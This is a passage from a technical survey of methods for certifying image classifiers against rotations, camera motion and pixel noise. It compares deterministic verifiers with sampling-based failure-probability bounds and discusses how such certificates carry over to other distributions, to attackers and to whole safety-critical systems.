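These two ReLU units clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, a step TSS had to leave out. The method also represents changes of hue, saturation and lightness as small sets of ReLU units. For shifts by whole pixels, it tests every possibility.

Mohapatra and colleagues report certified ranges 100 to 1,000 times larger than those obtained by converting the same transformation into a limit on how much each pixel can change. Splitting the parameter range enlarged the certified ranges by a further 100% to 300%.

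This approach works less well for rotation, because the verifier has to bound the sine, the cosine and each step of the interpolation separately, and every step loses some precision. Balunović and colleagues measured this loss using their own linear bounds for each operation. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, the step-by-step bounds certified 14% of images, while DeepG, which bounds the whole transformation at once, certified 90%.

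### Faster and tighter verifiers since 2023

PWL, introduced in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), replaces DeepG's single lines with bent ones. These follow the curve more closely but need a slower, exact solver for the network. Super-DeepG, introduced in *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), keeps the single lines but rewrites the calculation so that a graphics processor can handle all pixels and boxes at once.

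The table gives the share of all test images, including misclassified ones, that each method certified. "Piece" is the width of the intervals each method divided the range into.

| Method | Images and network | Range | Piece | Correct when unrotated | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | digits, 9,618 units | ±30° | 6° | 98% | 86% | 48 |
| PWL | digits, 9,618 units | ±30° | 6° | 98% | 91% | 28 |
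| Super-DeepG | digits, 9,618 units | ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 0.4 |
| DeepG | CIFAR-10, 45,216 units | ±10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 2,390 |
| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10, 45,216 units | ±10° | 1° | 74% | 65% | 1.9 |
| DeepG | CIFAR-10, 312,000 units | ±2° | not given | 84% | about 76% | 528 |
| DeepG | CIFAR-10, 558,000 units | ±2° | not given | 40% | about 33% | 1,652 |
| Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet, network from a 2024 verification contest | ±5° | 0.02° | 59% | 18% | 3.7 |

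DeepG could not verify 12 correctly labelled digits using six-degree pieces. Super-DeepG proved all 12 safe using one-degree pieces, so DeepG's failures were not due to errors by the network. Super-DeepG was up to 526 times faster, partly because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG needed to split the ten-degree range into 500 pieces and still certified fewer than a third of the correctly labelled images.

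Training affects these figures as much as the choice of verifier. FGV, a very fast verifier from 2022 that bounds each operation separately, levels off at 23% on the CIFAR-10 network where Super-DeepG certifies 65%. On a network trained for FGV, both verifiers certify 63% in about a second.

### Camera motion and black-box searches

When a camera turns sideways, a flat sign's perspective changes in a way that rotating or scaling the image cannot reproduce. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) derived formulas for how each pixel of a flat scene depends on the camera's position and angle, and extended PWL to these formulas. They certified 76% of digit images when the camera turned by up to 1 degree, 25% at 5 degrees and 0% at 10. For a network that detects runways, they certified 16% of images when the camera moved by 10 centimetres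 and 1% when it turned by 1 degree.

Such results do not establish that the networks are highly vulnerable, although Durand and colleagues take them as evidence of it. Their solver, VENUS, can decide exactly whether the network misclassifies any image in the enclosure, but that image may be one that no camera motion produces. On traffic signs, where they certified nothing, the solver also ran out of time 178 times. For digits rotated within the picture by up to 5 degrees, they certified 61%, while Super-DeepG certified 98% over a range of ±30 degrees. The networks differ, but splitting the range of camera motion into smaller pieces would probably raise those figures too, and Durand and colleagues name splitting as the usual remedy.

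Two other methods scale to larger models by searching the parameter range without using the weights. GeoRobust, from *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (2023), looks for the worst combination of transformations. In *Scalable Neural Network Geometric Robustness Validation via Hölder Optimisation* (2025), Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio present H²V, which searches along a single curve through a space of several parameters, and they apply it even to video. H²V estimates how fast the output can change as it searches, and they acknowledge that the search might settle on a local minimum and return a wrong verdict. Such searches are closer to sampling than to proof when they have no proven limit on that rate of change.

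### PT-LiRPA: sampled limits inside a proof

PT-LiRPA, by Marzari and colleagues, combines sampling with bound propagation. It runs random inputs through the network, records the smallest and largest input to each hidden unit, and widens these limits slightly. A verifier such as CROWN then uses them in place of the limits it would otherwise calculate. Tighter limits make the verifier's lines fit better and raise the lower bound on the lead.

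Marzari and colleagues tested this on pixel noise, with 350,000 samples and ten images per network. The table shows the average noise per pixel that each method certified. The stated confidence is 99% for every method except CROWN. PROVEN's figures come from its original paper.

| Network | CROWN | PROVEN | Randomized smoothing | CROWN with PT-LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
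| Digits, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.067 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.0024 | 0.0026 | 0.0078 | 0.0087 |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0063 | 0.0047 |

In one check on a digit, an exact solver found the true ranges of all ten outputs. The PT-LiRPA ranges contained all of them and were tighter than those from an improved version of CROWN. This is encouraging, but the general guarantee is much weaker than a reader might infer from the table.

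Marzari and colleagues prove two kinds of statement, the weaker of which is that the final bound holds for at least a share $R$ of the region. For a network with 1,000 units, $R = 0.999$ and 99% confidence, their formula requires 11.5 million samples for each unit. But a positive lead on 99.9% of the region is the same as probabilistic robustness at a tolerance of 0.001. Counting failures establishes this at the same confidence if 4,603 runs of the whole network produce none.

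The stronger statement covers every input in the region. It rests on extreme value theory, which infers the end of a distribution from the spacing of the most extreme samples. Let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be the two smallest values seen at a unit. The method lowers the limit to

$$Y_1 - \frac{Y_2 - Y_1}{(1-\beta)^{-a} - 1},$$

where $\beta$ is the accepted chance that this limit is wrong. The number $a$, which the method estimates from the sample, describes the tail: the chance of a value within $y$ of the true minimum is proportional to $y^a$. With $m$ units there are $2m$ limits, so the joint confidence is $1 - 2m\beta$.

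The printed exponent appears to be inverted. For a tail of this form, the quantity $\big((Y_1 - \ell)/(Y_2 - \ell)\big)^a$, where $\ell$ is the true minimum, is uniform between 0 and 1, so the exponent in the correction should be $-1/a$. With $\beta = 1\%$, the printed formula gives a limit that is wrong 4% of the time when $a = 2$ and 63% of the time when $a = 10$.

The joint confidence causes a larger problem. At $\beta = 0.01$, the average correction for the two-layer digit network was 8.8% of the smallest observed value. But with 1,024 units, this $\beta$ puts $1 - 2m\beta$ far below zero, so there is no joint guarantee. A joint confidence of 99% requires $\beta$ to be about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. The correction is roughly proportional to $1/\beta$, so at that $\beta$ it would be about 2,000 times larger, or about 180 times the smallest observed value. Limits that wide would be useless,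 and it is hard to see how the certified noise levels in the table could have the stated confidence. The algorithm also draws new samples whenever it splits the region, and $1 - 2m\beta$ doesn't include the extra chances of error.

Even a corrected formula would assume that the sample reaches the part of the tail where the power law holds. In the earlier sum of 784 pixels with independent noise of up to $r$, the worst case, which an attacker would aim for, is a change of $784r$, but the largest of 350,000 samples is typically only about $75r$. In the small network with two inputs, the sampled upper limit on the output was 18.83 after the correction, still just below the true maximum.

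Certifying the five-layer CIFAR-10 network took 82 seconds instead of 26, and Marzari and colleagues attribute half a second to sampling. Sampling probably accounts for much more of the difference, because they drew the samples 120 times and each draw requires over ten trillion arithmetic operations.

### Choosing between sampling and proof

| | Counting failures | Deterministic verification |
|---|---|---|
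| Access to the model | outputs only | weights and structure, plus a formula for the transformation |
| Networks in published tests | ImageNet models | up to 558,000 units, small images |
| Several parameters at once | same number of runs | cost grows exponentially with their number |
| Result when it succeeds | at most a share $\varepsilon$ fails, at confidence $1-\alpha$ | no transformation in the range fails |
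| Result when it does not | often an example of a failure | usually undecided |
| Source of false certificates | an unlucky sample, with probability at most $\alpha$ | mistakes in the mathematics or the software |

Super-DeepG divides each parameter's range into $N$ parts, so the number of boxes it must check grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With $N = 250$, one parameter gives 250 boxes and four give 3.9 billion. Counting failures among random samples at a tolerance of 0.001 takes 6,905 samples with no failures in either case.

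Mistakes in verifiers are also a practical concern. Super-DeepG reuses PWL's code for calculating slope limits. Durand and colleagues found that this code had left out some candidate angles, and they added them. Such an omission can make a slope limit too small and a proof false, but they do not report any false certificate that resulted.

Verification is better for a small network and a transformation with one or two parameters, particularly if a single failing angle would be unacceptable. Super-DeepG takes 1.9 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, about as long as classifying 19,000 rotated copies at the speed assumed earlier. Sampling is better for large or proprietary models, for transformations without a usable formula (such as adding a smile with a generative model), and for networks that fail occasionally, where a verifier can at best confirm that a failure exists.

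An engineer can also use both. Suppose a verifier proves 55 of the 60 one-degree pieces between −30 and +30 degrees. Any failures then lie in the other five, so with uniform angles the failure probability is at most 8.3%. The engineer next draws 1,000 random angles from those five pieces only. If none of them fails, the Clopper-Pearson bound within the five pieces is 0.69% at 99.9% confidence, and the bound for the whole range is

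$$\frac{5}{60} \times 0.69\% \approx 0.06\%.$$

Sampling the whole range would take about 12,000 clean runs to reach the same figure.

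## What does a certificate say when transformations follow another distribution or an attacker chooses them?

Counting failures on sampled angles certifies a network for the distribution that the engineer sampled from. In use, the camera may tilt more or less than the sampled angles, and an attacker may choose the angle. The guarantee that remains depends on how strongly the new angles can concentrate where the network fails.

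### Carrying a certificate to another distribution

Let $q(\theta)$ be the density of the sampled angles and $q'(\theta)$ the density of the angles in use, and suppose that $q'$ is nowhere more than $r$ times $q$. If $F$ is the set of failing angles, the failure probability in use is

$$p' = \int_F q'(\theta)\,d\theta \le r\int_F q(\theta)\,d\theta = r\,p \le r\,\varepsilon.$$

This holds whenever the original certificate is true, so the confidence stays the same.

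Angles distributed uniformly between −10 and +10 degrees have a density of 1/20 per degree. If the camera in use tilts uniformly between −1 and +1 degrees, the density is 1/2 per degree and $r = 10$, so a tolerance of 0.1% becomes 1%. The guarantee gets weaker even though the new rotations are milder, because all the failures might lie close to zero. A failure window 0.02 degrees wide makes up 0.1% of the wide range and 1% of the narrow one. The sagging camera mount from the first chapter also reaches the limit exactly, with $r = 100$.

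Reusing the old samples gives about the same answer. About 690 of the 6,905 clean samples that certified a tolerance of 0.1% lie within 1 degree of zero, and 690 clean samples are enough to certify a tolerance of 1.0%. To certify the narrow range at 0.1%, the engineer needs 6,905 new angles from that range or 69,075 from the wide one.

The certificate guarantees almost nothing when the sampled range is much narrower than the range in use. If the engineer samples tilts of up to 1 degree and the camera tilts by up to 10, nine tenths of the angles in use could not have appeared in the sample, and the network might fail at all of them.

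Small tails outside the sampled range barely weaken the bound, because only their probability has to be added to it. If the tilt in use is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, its peak density is four times the sampling density of 1/20, and the probability that the tilt exceeds 10 degrees is about $6 \times 10^{-7}$. The transferred tolerance is therefore 0.4%.

Wang and colleagues use a different measure, the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The failure probability can rise by at most this distance. For the change from 10 degrees to 1 degree, the distance is 0.9 and the bound is useless. But if 99.9% of tilts follow the sampled distribution and the rest follow an unknown one, the distance is at most 0.1%, even though the density ratio may be infinite. A tolerance of 0.1%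 then becomes 0.2%.

The density ratio grows quickly with the number of independent parameters. Narrowing a range of angles by 1% gives $r = 1.01$, but narrowing uniform noise by 1% on each of the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image gives $r = 0.99^{-3072} \approx 2.6 \times 10^{13}$. The inequality is therefore useful for rotations and brightness shifts, but it cannot extend a certificate for pixel noise even to slightly weaker noise.

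It also gives no guarantee against an attacker who picks a single angle. The attacker chooses that angle with probability one, but it has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so no finite $r$ exists.

### Attackers who can only guess

Some attackers cannot search for a failing angle, such as the unsophisticated ones Wang and colleagues mention, who try random noise. Suppose such an attacker submits $m$ rotations drawn from the certified distribution. Each fools the network with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so by the union bound the chance that at least one does is at most $m\varepsilon$. At a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$, ten tries succeed with probability at most 1%. With 1,000 independent tries, the chance can reach 63%.

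To keep the attacker's chance of success below 1%, the tolerance has to be $0.01/m$. At 99.9% confidence, the engineer must test about 691 rotations for every one that the attacker may try. Protecting against 1,000 tries takes about 691,000 clean runs per photograph, or 69 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. A system that blocks users after ten attempts needs only 6,905 clean runs.

The density ratio also covers attackers with partial control. Suppose an attacker can aim at any angle up to 9.5 degrees either way, with a uniformly distributed error of up to half a degree in either direction. The density of the resulting angle is 1 per degree, so $r = 20$, and each try succeeds with probability at most $20\varepsilon$. The probability that at least one of $m$ tries succeeds is at most $20m\varepsilon$, even if the attacker chooses each target after seeing the earlier results, because the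 density limit holds for every try regardless of those results.

All this concerns one certified photograph. An attacker who can also choose the photograph will start with one that has no certificate.

### The worst distribution in a family

If nobody knows the distribution in use, an assessor can specify a family of distributions and ask for the worst. Wang and colleagues call the result non-parametric probabilistic robustness, or NPPR. For a family $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions over the allowed transformations,

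$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x) = \inf_{Q \in \mathcal{P}}\; \Pr_{\theta \sim Q}\big[h(T_\theta(x)) = c\big].$$

NPPR is at most $1-p$ for every distribution in the family. It is at least the worst-case robustness score, which is 1 if the network fails on no allowed transformation and 0 otherwise, because a network that never fails is right under every distribution. If the family includes distributions that always return the same transformation, NPPR equals the worst-case score.

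The photograph with a single failure window between 7.00 and 7.01 degrees shows how much depends on the family.

| Permitted distributions | NPPR |
|---|---|
| Uniform from −10 to +10 degrees only | 99.95% |
| Uniform on any interval at least 1 degree wide | 99% |
| Uniform on any interval at least 0.1 degrees wide | 90% |
| Any single angle | 0% |

So the assessor no longer has to name a distribution but must say how concentrated one may be, which may be just as hard to justify. No search for the worst distribution is needed if the family contains every distribution whose density is at most $r$ times the sampled one. The worst member then puts as much weight as it can on the failing angles, so its failure probability is exactly $rp$, or 1 if $rp$ is larger. Counting failures is then enough to prove that NPPR is at least $1 - r\varepsilon$.

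### Searching with a mixture of Gaussians

That bound is useless for pixel noise, so Wang and colleagues train a small auxiliary network against the classifier to search for a bad distribution.

1. The auxiliary network reads features of the image, its label or both, and outputs the weights, centres and spreads of several Gaussian distributions, usually seven.
2. The method picks one Gaussian according to the weights and draws a coarse noise pattern from it.
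3. It enlarges the pattern to the size of the image and squashes it so that no pixel value changes by more than a fixed budget.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the auxiliary network so that the noise lowers the lead of the correct label. Because picking one Gaussian has no gradient, the method blends them during this step.
5. After training, the method draws fresh noise for test images and counts how often the classifier is still right.

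The table shows results for ResNet-18 with a budget of 16/255, about 6% of the pixel range. Each result is a share of the images that the network labels correctly without noise. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

| Dataset | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Learned noise | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.2% | 95.3% | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 58.7% | 0.0% |
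| TinyImageNet | 95.2% | 92.3% | 53.2% | 0.0% |

The learned noise exposes weaknesses that uniform and Gaussian noise miss. But each figure estimates robustness only under the distribution that the search found. A worse distribution may exist, so the true NPPR can be lower, and the estimate is not a proven lower bound. Wang and colleagues call their estimator conservative, which is true compared with the usual noise distributions. But they acknowledge in an appendix that a limited number of Gaussians can only give a value at or above the ideal one.

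Experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that their estimates of the minimum accuracy are well above the true minimum. The worst noise that can depend on the image should be at least as harmful as the worst noise that can't, because the first kind includes the second. But on CIFAR-10 the network was right 84.2% of the time under the image-dependent noise they found and 73.3% under the independent noise, so the search for image-dependent noise missed the minimum by at least 10.9 points. On a small subset of images, the estimate fell from 39% after 100 rounds of training to 31% after 300 and 25% after 500, with no sign of levelling off. Searching over full-size noise instead of coarse patterns lowered one estimate from 64.9% to 36.9%. Wang and colleagues left that version out of their main results because it took a lot of computation, was unstable, and would not scale to larger images.

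A low value within the family also gives no protection against transformations outside it. On TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 correctly classified 33.8% of the images under the mildest motion blur, compared with 53.2% under the learned noise. Blur can change pixels by more than the budget allows.

### Does worst-case training also help against random changes?

Since worst-case robustness implies a failure probability of zero, training for the worst case might make separate training for random noise unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues used PRBench to examine this on seven datasets. The next table adds attacks and several newer methods to the earlier comparison of three training methods, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a pixel budget of about 0.03. All accuracies are shares of the whole test set, converted from the published figures where necessary.

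| Training | Right without noise | Right, and at most 1% of noise fails | Right under AutoAttack | Seconds per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 3 |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 83.2% | 0.0% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 82.2% | 46.3% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 85.9% | 44.8% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 84.8% | 44.0% | 160 |

CVaR trains on the most harmful of 20 random noise patterns. PGD is standard adversarial training. KL-PGD searches for the pixel changes that alter the class probabilities most, and AT-PR searches for the failure in the widest region of failures.

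Zhang and colleagues conclude that probabilistic robustness comes "for free" with adversarial training, which is true among images the network already labels correctly. Over all images, training with random noise does best and KL-PGD does about as well as ordinary training, but only the last three methods give any protection against an attacker. A developer who needs that protection has little reason to add separate training for random noise, while adversarial training would lower accuracy for a developer who doesn't need it.

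As in the earlier comparison with uniform noise, adversarial training does best once the noise is four times stronger than in training. With Gaussian noise of that strength, a network trained on uniform noise labelled both the original and a noisy copy correctly 46% of the time. The figure was 66% for a network trained on weaker Gaussian noise and 77% for one trained adversarially with PGD.

PRBench draws only 100 noise patterns per image, so it cannot tell apart failure probabilities far below 1%. An image with a failure probability of 3% passes the 1% test about one time in five. Zhang and colleagues call their hypothesis deliberately bold and say that it does not make the specialised methods obsolete.

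### Probabilistic adversarial training

The main theorem of *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (PAT), from September 2026, bounds the failure probability under random noise with a relative entropy, an entropy and a normalising constant. Written out, these terms cancel and leave something much simpler. Let $\ell$ be the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. When the network is wrong, that probability is at most one half, so $\ell$ is at least $\ln 2$. Markov's inequality then gives

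$$p \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell]}{\ln 2},$$

where the average is over the random noise. The theorem has the same form, with the smallest loss of any mislabelled image in place of $\ln 2$. Improving the bound therefore means lowering the average loss on randomly perturbed images, which is plain training with random noise.

The practical algorithm instead generates adversarial images by taking random steps that favour a high loss and closeness to the original. It then trains on these images with weights $e^{-\beta\ell}$, which are smaller for images with a higher loss. At the suggested $\beta = 0.001$, an image with a loss of 10 gets a weight only 1% lower than an image with no loss. The method is thus close to ordinary adversarial training with a different attack, and the theorem does not explain its results.

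On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, at the largest noise scale of 0.2, PAT reached a probabilistic robustness of 80.6%, compared with 77.0% for PGD training. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 45.8% for PGD training. PAT may partly be trading worst-case robustness for average robustness, as the PAT paper argues. Removing the weights led to a drop of 3.1 points on CIFAR-100 with a wider network but made no difference with ResNet-18. The weights are nearly equal and should hardly matter, so the 3.1-point drop may come from variation between training runs. The comparison also leaves out training on random noise, which is the method the bound actually supports.

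### Safety, security and the choice of angle

Zhao argues that the two kinds of robustness serve different purposes. Security requires worst-case evaluation because attackers look for the worst case. For safety and reliability, it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable threshold, and Zhao says worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for large models in benign environments. Zhao also co-wrote the work on NPPR, PRBench and PAT, so these sources represent one side of the debate better than the other.

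There is a strong argument for judging a classifier by its worst case wherever someone gains from a wrong label. The CIFAR-10 network above classified 97.2% of uniformly perturbed images correctly but none under attack, so high accuracy under random noise is not evidence of security. The worst case also matters for safety when there is no attacker, because natural conditions can keep the input at an angle where the classifier fails, as the sagging mount does.

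However, requiring a classifier to withstand every transformation would rule out most useful networks, and training towards that goal reduces accuracy on ordinary images. A failure probability is more informative for a camera on a bumpy road, if the engineer can defend the assumed distribution and limit how far it may drift. At a face-recognition gate, that probability bounds the success rate only of attackers who have to guess.

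### From a model to a system

The acceptable failure probability for a classifier depends on the system it is part of. Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system, including its backups and human oversight. The assessor should first choose a measure for the system. Failures per hour suits systems that run continuously, such as flight control, and failures per demand suits systems that wait for a signal, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. Standards such as IEC 61508 set limits for these measures. The assessor then has to match the sampled distribution to conditions in use, count the errors that matter to the system as failures, and carry the statistical uncertainty through the calculation.

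A small error rate per picture can still mean many errors per hour. A camera that takes 30 pictures per second takes 108,000 per hour, so even if every picture meets a tolerance of 0.1%, the network may give 108 wrong labels per hour on average.

Pictures without a certificate usually matter more than the tolerance. For the rotated digits in the CC-Cert experiments, 97.6% of images had a certificate that supports a tolerance of 0.35% without further assumptions. The network might fail on every rotation of the other 2.4%. For a random digit and a random angle, the failure probability is therefore bounded only by about

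$$2.4\% + 0.35\% \approx 2.7\%.$$

Accounting for the small sample of 500 digits raises this to 5.7% at 99.9% confidence. Tightening the tolerance to $10^{-10}$ would remove only the 0.35%.

Redundancy can help, but Zhao warns that the calculation has to account for dependence between failures. Suppose a car misses a stop sign only if the network mislabels three pictures in a row, each with a failure probability of 0.1%. If the failures were independent, the chance of missing the sign would be $10^{-9}$. But a camera's tilt hardly changes in a thirtieth of a second, so all three pictures may fall in the same failure window, and the separate certificates guarantee only that the chance is at most 0.1%.

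The engineer can avoid assuming independence by treating the three angles as one transformation parameter. The engineer then draws triples of angles from recordings of real camera shake and counts those for which all three labels are wrong. If this happens for none of 6,905 triples, its probability is at most 0.1%, with 99.9% confidence. Lowering that bound to $10^{-9}$ would take 6.9 billion triples without such a failure.
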